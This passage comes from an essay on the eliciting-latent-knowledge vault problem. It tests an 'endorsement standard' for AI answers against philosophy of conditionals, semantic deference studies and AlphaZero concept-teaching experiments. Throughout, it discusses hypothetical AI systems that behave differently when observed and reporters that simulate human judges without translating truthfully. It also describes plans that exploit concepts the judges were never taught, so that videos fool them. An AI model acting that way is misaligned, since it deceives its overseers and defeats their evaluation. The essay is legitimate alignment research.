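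That dispute matters for general theories of truth, but we don't need to settle it for the vault. The lamp example is about a diamond, and its conditional fails on any ordinary understanding of what would happen if someone turned on a lamp. Wright states the requirement behind such examples, which is that a fact can be defined by a judge's response in certain conditions only if bringing about those conditions is guaranteed not to change the fact. The diamond's weight probably meets this requirement. Whether the AI behaves the same way when people study it is a factual question, and people may have to ask the AI to find out.

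### Dispositions that vanish when tested

The same problem arises for ordinary physical properties. We can't define a live wire as one that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, because the test can change whether the wire is live. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time, so a dead wire passes the test. A device that works in reverse cuts the power to a live wire at the moment of contact, so the wire fails. Philosophers now call dispositions *finkish* when a test would remove them in this way. The nightly rebuilding in the vault is finkish because the lamp that would reveal it also stops it.

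David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. A disposition has some basis in the object itself, such as the structure of a fragile glass. Lewis asked what would happen if the object underwent the test and kept that basis long enough to respond. The live wire now counts as live, because it would conduct if the device left it alone. For the vault, we ask what the judge would say if she held up her lamp and the AI went on rebuilding anyway. She would correctly say that it rebuilt the diamond.

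This repair requires whoever writes the condition to know which features of the vault to hold constant, which may be what the owner is trying to find out. It also can't help with the sentence "No human has learned this model's concepts", because holding that fact constant while a judge learns the concepts would mean imagining both that a human has learned them and that no human has.

Another option is to replace the "would" conditional with a disposition. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* lists Johnston's version of this as one of three repairs from the literature. The chameleon's green skin is disposed to look green, even though the animal never lets anyone see it in good light. Similarly, a correct answer might be one that is disposed to win a judge's endorsement, even if something would interfere. But the owner can observe a disposition only through tests, and she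 needs a rule for deciding when something has interfered with a test. She therefore still has to choose the right conditions.

*The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa 2006) leaves open that a definition containing "would" could succeed, despite the many counterexamples. It suggests that finkish cases depend partly on a rule in the standard theories of conditionals. In those theories, people evaluate a claim about what would happen by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one, and no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself. If the condition already holds, the claim is therefore true or false according to what actually happens. Dever and colleagues suggest exploring a different kind of conditional, without that rule. They treat finkish cases as a way to find out what people assume when they use conditionals, rather than as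 a general recipe for refuting definitions.

This is a reason to fix the wording of the endorsement standard before giving up on it. But a new theory of conditionals would be a lot of theory for this purpose, and anyone who adopted it would still have to decide whose situation the judge is describing.

### Applying the standard only where the judge exists

Wright's own repair is to move the ideal conditions to the front of the sentence. The original definition said that *p* is true if and only if the judge would endorse it in ideal conditions. Wright's version is:

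> If a judge were to assess *p* in good enough conditions, then *p* would be true if and only if she believed it.

The fact and the belief now belong to the same situation. In daylight the chameleon is red and the observer believes it is red, so the two agree. After the learning, the statement "no human has learned the model's concepts" is false, and the judge believes it is false. Plantinga's argument does not apply to this version, which makes no claim about whether *p* is true when nobody is in good enough conditions. Wright calls such statements provisional biconditionals, and Rudolf Carnap made a similar move in the 1930s when he discussed words such as "soluble".

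Wright regards the restriction as an advantage. For example, a statement about a murder may be true even though the only person well placed to confirm it was a witness who is long dead. His view still rules out a substantial possibility, that a theory could pass every test humans could rationally apply and yet be false.

For the owner, the restriction is more serious. She is asking about a vault that nobody has studied to completion, and a provisional biconditional describes only how verdict and fact would match if someone had. To apply it to today's vault, she needs the further premise that the learning would not change the answer. Then if the answer is yes today, it would still be yes after the learning, so the judge would believe yes. If the answer is no today, it would still be no, and the judge would not believe yes. The premise is plausible for the diamond's weight but false for the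 question about the lock. It is also false in the lamp case, and the owner has no way of knowing that.

Wright also insists on an informative description of good-enough conditions. If they are defined as whatever would make the judge right, even the strongest realist can accept the biconditional, and the owner learns nothing from it.

The repair guards against changes caused by the learning but not against changes caused by the judge's verdict. Suppose the AI leaves the diamond in place until the fully taught judge certifies that it is there, and removes it the moment she does. Her conditions are excellent and the diamond is there when she begins to speak, but what she endorses is false by the time she has endorsed it.

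### Judging the actual situation from outside

A different repair keeps the judge's learning hypothetical but has her rule on the owner's actual situation. She asks whether anyone had learned the model's concepts in the situation the owner described, not in her own, and the answer is no. In the lamp example, what she would have seen by lamplight is irrelevant, so she studies the records of the dark night and concludes that the AI rebuilt the diamond.

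This also blocks Plantinga's argument. If we again substitute *I* for *p*, the statement "Someone has completed the learning" is now true of the owner's situation if and only if the judge would endorse it *as a claim about the owner's situation*. She would not, because she can tell her own situation from the owner's, so her confidence that she has completed the learning no longer matters.

Adding a date to the question partly achieves this. The answer to "Had anyone learned the model's concepts by this morning?" stays the same however much people learn next year. But a date is not enough when the judge's existence would require a different past, or when the question covers all of time, as in "Will anyone ever learn them?" In those cases, the judge has to reason about a course of events in which she never became a judge.

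The judge needs some way to know about such a course of events. In a 1985 paper on whether every truth could be known, Dorothy Edgington allowed a thinker in one possible situation to know truths about another. Timothy Williamson objected that a merely possible thinker has no contact with our situation, and so no obvious way to pick it out except by describing it completely. The vault example allows a more modest solution. Someone can save the predictor's internal state and the sensor data this morning, and imagine handing the judge that file, which identifies the situation for her.

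The file also limits what she can find out, since she can't recover anything that neither the sensors nor the predictor registered. She also has to use the file without letting facts about her own time influence her, which is harder than it sounds after years of lessons. When developers use her verdict to evaluate the reporter, she must still treat the predictor's picture as accurate, even where it is mistaken.

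### An example to follow or advice to take

Moral philosophers made a similar repair when they tried to define what a person has reason to do. Michael Smith compared two versions of the idea that people have reason to do what they would want if they were fully rational. On the *example model*, a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would do in its own circumstances. On the *advice model*, she has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances.

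Smith illustrated the difference with a man who has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he isn't, and he will probably hit his opponent if he goes near him, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court at once.

Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person works in the same way. In a 1986 paper he described Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An idealized Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Railton doesn't ask what the idealized Lonnie would want to drink himself, since the idealized Lonnie might not be thirsty or even ill.

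The original schema allows the example model, in which the correct answer for the owner is whatever the judge would say in the judge's own circumstances. In the advice model, the judge considers the owner's circumstances instead, which gives the right results for the lamp and the lock.

But advice about what to do is different from an answer to a question. Suppose a thief is waiting outside the vault, and the truth about the nightly rebuilding would frighten the owner into opening it. A wise adviser who cared about the diamond might want her to hear that nothing has happened, and under the advice model, taken literally, that falsehood would be the answer to give. The endorsement standard therefore has to borrow only part of the model: the judge should consider the owner's circumstances, but she should endorse an answer because it is true of those circumstances, not because believing it would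 be good for the owner.

Even with this restriction, the owner may find the answer incomprehensible. In moral philosophy, Robert Johnson argued in 1999 that internalists about reasons, who hold that a person's reasons must be able to move her to act, can avoid the conditional fallacy only by weakening the link between reasons and motivation. Similarly, an answer can be correct for the owner's question even though she has no way to understand why. The example model has the same drawback because its judge has taken the same lessons, so this drawback is no reason to prefer that model.

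### A corrected schema

The most useful repair for the vault combines the outside viewpoint with the restricted form of advice:

> Suppose a person asks question *Q* about situation *s* at time *t*. Answer *A* is correct if and only if judge *H*, after learning ontology *O* by path *L*, would endorse *A* as true of *s* at *t*, using a record of *s* that was complete at *t*.

Words such as "I", "here" and "now" keep the meaning they had for the person who asked. *s* excludes the judge's learning and that learning's effects on the vault. "No human has learned this model's concepts" therefore counts as correct today, and so does "yes" to the question about last night's rebuilding.

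The new wording doesn't settle the Euthyphro contrast, so a user still has to say whether endorsement makes the answer correct or indicates that it is. Some types of question also continue to cause trouble:

- Questions about the judge's verdict. Suppose the owner asks, "Would the fully taught judge answer 'no' to this question?" If the judge says no, the true answer is yes. If she says yes, the true answer is no. A record of the vault can't help, because the question is about the hypothetical judge.
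- Questions about a future that the teaching or the verdict would affect, such as "Will anyone disturb the diamond this year?" Someone has to specify whether the lessons take place in the future under discussion, and whether the AI hears what the judge decides.
- Questions about things that left no trace in the record. If the night guard hummed a tune that no sensor picked up and the predictor never represented, there is a fact about which tune it was, but the judge can endorse no answer. Someone who uses the schema as a definition has to say that no answer naming a tune is correct. Someone who uses it as evidence can say that the evidence is missing.
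- Questions about how things strike people who have not taken the lessons, such as "Would this fake fool my friends?" The judge may find the fake obvious. She has to predict the reactions of untaught people, and her own reaction is a poor guide to theirs.
- Questions about what to do, such as "Should I open the vault?" The answer may depend on what the owner knows, what she can manage, and how she would react to hearing it. The judge can say what would happen if the owner opened the door, but the schema supplies no rule for turning that forecast into a recommendation.

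## Deciding who should do the learning: experts or ordinary speakers

The corrected schema still needs a judge, and choosing one also means choosing whose use of words will count. Suppose the vault's owner, a jeweler, and a physicist who studies crystals take the same lessons in the predictor's concepts and come to understand the nightly rebuilding equally well. They may still disagree about Question 2, whether this is the diamond the owner put there, because they used those words differently before the lessons. The owner may be thinking of the stone her grandmother wore, the jeweler of what a buyer would accept, and the physicist of a lattice of carbon atoms.

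### Why experts look like the natural choice

Putnam gave the best-known argument for leaving such matters to experts in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, so something outside his head must have determined which trees the word referred to.

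Putnam explains this by saying that speakers divide up the work of meaning as they divide up other work. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a ring is really gold. The wearers need the word "gold" but don't need to know how to test for it, because they can go to somebody who does. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labor*. Relying on others to settle what a word applies to is called *semantic deference*.

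Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words that ordinary speakers rely on experts to apply. "Chair" is not such a word, but "water" became one with the rise of chemistry. Most adults now know the formula H2O, but few could tell water from a liquid that closely resembled it.

Tyler Burge added a medical example in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh, and the doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. In the version given in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind*, the man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong, rather than protesting that he was using "arthritis" in a sense of his own.

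Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" covers a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. According to McKinsey, who summarizes the argument to challenge it, this second man seems to have beliefs about the wider class of ailments, not about arthritis. The two men are alike on the inside, so Burge concludes that what people believe depends partly on how others around them use words. The vault example relies only on the less controversial observation that the patient accepted the correction.

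Together, these examples support an argument for training experts:

1. The owner uses "diamond" as a public word, although she could not tell a diamond from a good imitation.
2. If a gemologist told her that her stone was cubic zirconia, she would stop calling it a diamond.
3. An answer to her question is therefore correct when it fits the gemologist's criteria, even if she has never heard of them.
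4. Somebody has to find out what in the predictor's model of atoms meets those criteria, and a person who already knows them is in the best position to do so.
5. The gemologist should therefore be the one who takes the lessons.

The argument is convincing if the owner wants to know whether a thief has left a fake. It is much weaker for Question 2, where the disagreement is about whether the rebuilt stone is the *same* diamond, not whether it is a diamond. The word "same" is more like "chair" than like "gold". Philosophers have written about sameness for more than two thousand years, but people rarely consult them when deciding whether a belonging that has changed is still the same one.

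### What speakers do when experts correct them

Step 2 is a prediction about behavior, and psychologists have tested similar predictions on other words. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, asked people how much H2O they thought various liquids contained, and compared their estimates with what people call water. Across four experiments with 159 undergraduates, neither the presence of H2O nor its proportion explained well which liquids people call water. Participants estimated that tea was 91% H2O and salt water 83%, though only the salt water is called "water". Malt found that a liquid's use, location and source may matter too. She suggested that "water" has both a strict chemical sense and a looser everyday one.

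Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, studied how people respond to a scientific discovery. They gave students stories about seven kinds of thing, including cats, water and gold, and asked them to mark statements as true or false. In one story, scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars, including the student's own cat, Tibby. Putnam had claimed that people would keep calling these creatures cats, and would be right to do so. A student who agrees should accept the statement that Tibby is a cat we were mistaken about, and reject the statement that she is not a cat.

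In the first experiment, with 28 students, 58% of the paired answers across the seven kinds fitted this pattern. In the second, with 37 students, 76% did. In another story only Tibby turns out to be a robot, so on Putnam's theory she was never a cat. Here only 46% of the pairs fitted the theory in the first experiment and 47% in the second. Many of the other pairs were contradictory, because students marked both statements true or both false. They did this in about a third of the pairs in the first experiment and in 15% to 20% in the second, although most students in the second experiment said that nobody could consistently answer that way.

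Braisby and colleagues take the contradictions as a sign that the words have more than one sense. If so, a fully taught judge who must answer Question 2 with "yes" or "no" could give either answer, depending on the question's wording.

Unlike these experiments, Braisby's *Deference in Categorisation* (2001) directly tested speakers' judgments against experts', using stories about genetically modified apples, potatoes, salmon and chicken. Students read that a product looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal, and that most biologists said it was, or was not, an apple (for example). Other students read the same stories with "shoppers" in place of "biologists". The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the group in the story.

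| Modification | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Genetically modified", no details | 87.5% | 75.6% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Half the genetic material from the same broad group (for salmon, other fish) | 85.8% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 55.0% |
| Half the genetic material from outside that group | 62.9% | 72.7% | 44.3% | 68.8% |

Another group of students, who weren't told anyone's opinion, accepted 96% of the products in the top row, so the biologists' "no" had a large effect. But about a quarter of the answers in that row still disagreed with the biologists, and one participant wrote, "The apple we eat is not defined by biologists". The shoppers also had some influence, although they have no special knowledge of genes, so part of what looks like deference may be ordinary conformity.

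*Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (Braisby, 2003) found a similar result for chemicals. Students read about water, salt, soap and vitamin C that a new process had altered so much that each needed a new formula. Of 60 students who learned what most chemists called the product, half followed the chemists in every story. Of 60 others who learned what most shoppers called it, nine followed the shoppers in every story. Braisby attributes the difference, about 35% of people, to the chemists' expertise. The participants were British psychology students judging invented products, so the percentages may not apply to jewelers and diamonds, but they show that a sizable share of people, though not everyone, defers to experts.

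A defender of Putnam can reply that his theory is about what words refer to, and that even a majority of speakers can misapply a word. Braisby and colleagues grant that no survey could refute the view that things have essences. But the endorsement standard is for judging answers to questions people ask, and how people use words is the main evidence of what they are asking.

### How the setting changes the answer

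Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, a distant planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, which he abbreviates to XYZ. He thought this liquid was clearly not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online to judge this story and similar ones about gold and tigers, and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks.

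Of those who read the standard story about water, 54% chose the statement that the liquid is water in one sense but in another sense is not truly water at all. Only 25% said simply that it was not water, and 21% said simply that it was. For gold, 68% chose the two-sense statement, and for tigers, 42% did.

In a further experiment with 456 people, Tobia and colleagues added a setting. Some participants read that a university had to supply its students with water for a practical science test. Others read that a town prohibited residents from making pools of water at home without approval. Participants were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid "water" under the town's rule than in the science test. The town presumably cares about how a pool affects the neighborhood, which hardly depends on the liquid's chemical formula.

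The researchers found the same difference among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, nearly all from elite universities, when they asked about fast-growing modified salmon. More education did not make people use the scientific sense everywhere.

Tobia and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that such words have two senses, but they allow for others. For example, people might have one concept and weight its parts differently in different settings. On either account, what experts call a thing doesn't settle what a particular speaker was asking.

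### Whale oil and tomatoes

Courts have had to choose between usages of a word. In New York in 1818, a merchant, Samuel Judd, refused to pay a $75 inspection fee on three casks of sperm whale oil. According to the *Publishers Weekly* review of *Trying Leviathan*, D. Graham Burnett's history of the case, Judd claimed that the law required inspection only for fish oil, and that whale oil was not fish oil. The inspector, Maurice, sued him.

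According to *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, Maurice's lawyers argued that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Judd called Samuel Mitchill, a former senator who taught natural history and chemistry at Columbia. Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice, the inspector.

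A newspaper report from the time, reprinted in Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), puts the whalers on the winning side and the "modern literati" on the other. Whalers knew a great deal about whales, so ignorance did not simply beat expertise. The whalers sorted animals for a different purpose than Mitchill did.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). Under the Tariff Act of 1883, importers paid a 10% duty on vegetables but none on ripe fruit. The Nix family, who imported produce, sued the collector of the port of New York to recover the duty he had charged them on tomatoes. Their lawyer read out dictionary definitions and called two witnesses from the fruit and vegetable trade, who said that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in the business. The court ruled unanimously against the family. Justice Horace Gray wrote that a tomato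 is botanically the fruit of a vine but is a vegetable in everyday speech, because people eat it with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

Expert judges would have reversed the result in both disputes. A panel of zoologists would have spared Judd the fee, and a panel of botanists would have returned the Nixes' money. More knowledge would not have helped the losing side, however. A juror could have learned all of Mitchill's anatomy and still found for Maurice, because no one can learn from anatomy which barrels a legislature wanted inspected.

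This suggests that, under the endorsement standard, the purpose of a question should decide whose usage counts. The botanist's usage counts if someone asks about tomatoes in order to breed them, while the usage of the trade or the public counts if she asks in order to pay a customs bill. This rule narrows down the candidates, but those who remain may still disagree. If New York's merchants had regularly sent back whale oil when they had ordered fish oil, a jury that cared only about commerce might have found for Judd without any testimony from zoologists.

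A court also has to rule one way or the other, so Maurice either got his fee or did not. A reporter can instead tell the owner that a tomato is a fruit to botanists and a vegetable to customs officers, and let her say which she meant.

### Does deference end with the AI?

An owner who defers to a jeweler should presumably also defer to anyone who knows more than the jeweler. The jeweler may send difficult stones to a laboratory, and the predictor tracks the atoms in the vault better than any laboratory could. If the owner always defers to whoever knows most, the owner ends up deferring to the AI. The AI's verdict about "the diamond I put there" then becomes the correct one, and human judges no longer have a role because the endorsement standard approves whatever the AI says.

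One mistake in this argument is to confuse the predictor, which may know more than anyone, with the reporter, whose honesty the standard is supposed to test. If people deferred to the reporter from the start, both a human simulator and a direct translator would pass.

The argument also assumes that experts' judgments are final. *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about "social-kind" terms* distinguishes deference to the community's current usage, to current experts, and to the nature of the thing itself. Someone who wants "gold" to apply to whatever has the nature of gold treats the metallurgist as a guide who can be wrong. An AI in the metallurgist's place could also be wrong, so its judgment would be evidence of what counts as gold but wouldn't determine it.

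If the reporter is honest and the predictor almost never makes a mistake about atoms, the best reply is that experts earn deference about how things are, but not automatically about what the asker meant. The doctor in Burge's example has both kinds of authority, because he knows what is wrong with the thigh and also speaks for the medical usage that the patient was trying to follow. Mitchill's knowledge of how whales were built gave him no authority over a phrase in an inspection law. The AI is in Mitchill's position on Question 2. It can tell the owner that every atom in the stone is new, and she should believe it, but whether she was asking about a stone of new atoms depends on why she asked.

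An AI trained on enormous amounts of human writing may well predict what the owner meant better than her friends could, and perhaps better than she could say herself. Its predictions would then be useful evidence, but a prediction of her meaning is correct only if it matches what she meant, however confident the AI is. People can check a prediction by describing the rebuilding to the owner in plain words and asking whether she would still call the stone hers. If she says no and the AI had predicted yes, the usual conclusion should be that the AI was wrong.

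The owner doesn't have complete authority over her words either. Burge's patient was wrong about "arthritis" because he meant to use the public word, and his willingness to accept the correction is good evidence that he did. The participant who defended the apple would presumably have rejected a correction from a biologist. One can therefore test for deference by describing a case in which the expert and the speaker disagree and asking the speaker whose usage should stand.

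### When people judge AI output for a living

Developers already choose between experts and ordinary people when they hire labelers, and the two groups don't always want the same answers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 159 expert and lay readers compare short passages by trained writers and AI systems, all in the styles of well-known authors, without knowing who wrote them. When the researchers only prompted the AI systems, experts strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference), while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, both groups' preferences shifted toward the AI writing.

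Replacing the experts with an AI does not close such gaps. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), specialists and an AI judge each chose the better of two AI answers. The AI judge agreed with the specialists 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health.

A low rate of agreement doesn't show which side is mistaken. When a dietitian and a patient prefer different answers about salt, the dietitian is probably right about the facts, but the patient may be the better judge of whether the answer addressed her question. A developer who records only which answer each person preferred can't tell whether they disagreed about accuracy or relevance. The labelers would have to judge the two separately.

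### A procedure for choosing judges

The same separation is useful in the vault. A team that has to fill the slot for judge *H* could proceed as follows.

1. Find out what the asker will do with the answer. If she isn't available, list the likely purposes.
2. Separate what happened from whether her words cover it.
3. For each important word, give her a few invented cases in which experts and ordinary speakers disagree, and ask whose correction she would accept.
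4. For what happened, choose judges for their skill in that subject, and test them on staged cases with known answers.
5. For whether the words cover it, choose people who use the words for her purpose, and include her if possible. They need to learn enough of the model's concepts to understand what the judges in step 4 found.
6. Write down the choice of judges before anyone hears a verdict, so that nobody can pick the panel for its answer.

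The team chose these people for how they use certain words, but the lessons in step 5 may change that usage. This problem is separate from choosing the right people.

In Question 1, about the camera, the owner wants to know whether she can rely on the screen. Nearly all the difficulty is in working out what happened between the lens and the screen, so the team should train camera engineers, or people with similar skills, on the predictor's variables for the signal. The team can test them by sometimes feeding old footage to a spare camera. Ordinary usage matters only in odd cases, such as when a system fills in dropped frames with estimated images. An engineer might call that routine error correction, but the owner might not, because she wants to know whether a thief could be standing in one of those frames. Her usage should take priority for her purpose.

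Question 2 needs at least two sets of judges. Physicists can establish from the predictor's variables that the AI replaced the atoms and kept the arrangement. After that, the choice depends on the owner's purpose:

- If she wants to sell the stone, people in the diamond trade should judge. They distinguish natural diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, and a stone that a machine assembled last night will probably count as the second kind, however perfect the copy.
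- If she wants to know whether to file an insurance claim, the usage that counts is that of the policy, as insurers and courts would read it.
- If the stone was her grandmother's, she and her family should judge, after somebody has explained the rebuilding to them. Jewelers have no special authority here. The family might decide that the stone is gone, or that the design was what mattered all along.

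If the owner gives no purpose and nobody can reach her, the team has no good reason to prefer one of these panels. A reporter that meets the standard should answer that the stone has the same design but is made of new atoms, and ask why she wants to know.

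## Deciding what counts as having learned the model's concepts

The camera engineers need to learn the predictor's variables before they can judge whether the screen shows the real room. Someone has to decide in advance when they have learned enough.

"Learning a concept" can mean at least three things:

- *Forecasting*: the learner predicts what the model will predict.
- *Applying*: she uses the model's concept in situations that the lessons did not cover.
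- *Translating*: she can say how the concept relates to those she already had, and can tell when nothing matches.

The owner asks about a diamond, so the endorsement standard depends on whether the learner can translate the model's concepts into claims about the diamond. Forecasting is easier to test, but a learner can forecast perfectly without knowing where the diamond is.

### A perfect forecaster who cannot find the diamond

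Suppose that in the toy vault from the first section, only the video node keeps its label. The learner sees three switches, N1, N2 and N3, and memorizes their tables. N1 is on in 10 cases out of 100. When N1 is off, N3 is on and N2 is off. When N1 is on, N3 is off, and N2 is on one time in ten. The screen shows a diamond whenever N2 or N3 is on.

One morning N1 and N2 are on and N3 is off. She correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen. The owner then asks whether the diamond is in the room. The answer is no if N3 stands for the diamond and N2 for a doctored camera, and yes if it's the other way around. Both readings give the same forecast in every case, so her skill at forecasting can't help her choose between them.

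She might sensibly guess that N3 is the diamond, because it is on in 90 cases out of 100 and diamonds usually stay where people put them. But this guess relies on what she knows about vaults, not on anything in the tables. Imitative generalization has the same difficulty when people adopt a net that predicts well but has no familiar labels.

Being able to apply the concepts isn't enough either. She can work out what the screen would show if somebody switched N2 on by hand, or if the vault had a second camera, and still not know what N2 represents. She needs some evidence from outside the net. If she visited the room that morning and found an empty pedestal, she could rule out that N2 represents the diamond.

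People can also translate without forecasting. The owner's family can discuss whether the stone is still her grandmother's once somebody has explained the nightly rebuilding to them, even though none of them could calculate where a single atom will go. A judge therefore doesn't have to acquire all three abilities, one after another.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and it searches through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. The final version is *Bridging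 the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, on the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for each position. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that its search had considered, and solved this problem:

> minimize ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

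Here *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the activations along the better and the worse continuation. ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimizing it pushes most of the weights to zero. A working version also needs a margin between the two scores, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise satisfy the inequality. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they concentrated on positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

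Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested *teachability*. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

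The researchers also filtered for *novelty*. They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of those concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles for each concept, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never labeled the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

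| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked a pawn move, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour mattered because the pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

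That gain could easily be luck, since someone who solves a quarter of such puzzles without any teaching has about a 26% chance of solving at least two of four. The overall result is more persuasive. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. But their own counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, even if the gains and losses varied as little as those counts allow. That puts the average less than three standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement but much weaker.

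The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers acknowledge that the lessons may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think players at this level look for them anyway. They could compare AI students trained on a concept with AI students trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison group for the grandmasters. They call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

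Because the final puzzles were new, the study tested whether players could apply the concepts rather than recall answers. Its scoring may have missed some learning, since the preprint describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. The study did not test whether players could translate the concepts into human terms. Schut and colleagues concede that even their own examples may not make clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The researchers, not the players, drew a graph connecting the concept to ideas with human names, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces.

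Such connections are at least possible in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. Someone learning AlphaZero's concepts can therefore start from familiar ones, which may not be true of every predictor.

### Concepts that nobody could teach

Grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the teachability test, so the study supports the claim that top players can learn some of the concepts that an AI student can learn. It did not test how people would do with the other 97.6%. Some of those may have been removed because no suitable student existed, since the paper's figure also reflects its rule for choosing students. The filter could also reject concepts that people can learn and pass ones they can't, because the AI student, an earlier version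 of AlphaZero, shares the final version's architecture and a grandmaster does not.

This matters more for a vault than for a chess game. Suppose the team finds 1,000 candidate concepts in the predictor and teaches the 17 that survive similar filters, but the unknown property of transistors is among the rest. The judge could pass every exam on the concepts she was taught and still endorse "yes, the diamond is there" after a thief has taken it. A forum post, *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, connects this research to ELK and cites Collin Burns's argument that such methods offer an approach for the average case. But the vault's search procedure looks for plans whose videos please people, and a plan that exploits an untaught concept can produce such a video while the diamond disappears. The missing concept is therefore more likely to matter than one chosen at random.

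A forecasting exam can help expose the gap in a judge's concepts, but not if it covers only the video. A judge who has never heard of the transistor trick forecasts the same video as the predictor, though for a different reason, so the examiners should also ask her to forecast the predictor's other variables. If some of those change overnight in ways she can't account for, she is missing a concept and has a reason to withhold her endorsement, even if she doesn't know what the concept is.

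### New words for machine concepts

If the judge has no word for one of the predictor's variables, the team can invent a word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need many such words, partly because familiar labels encourage them to see what they expect. They mention a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of a text fairly well. They would rather call the network's concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

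The precaution would help in the vault. Engineers might find a combination of variables that is on whenever the right arrangement of atoms is on the pedestal. Labeling it diamond<sub>M</sub> rather than "the diamond" would keep them from unknowingly answering Question 2, whether this is the diamond the owner put there.

But Hewitt and colleagues admit that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. To try out the idea, they added a new word to Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example paired one of Gemma's responses that it had rated highly with one that it had rated poorly. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for responses that were "extremely not" good. The word influenced the model slightly, but the experiment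 did not test whether any person had learned what makes a response good by Gemma's ratings.

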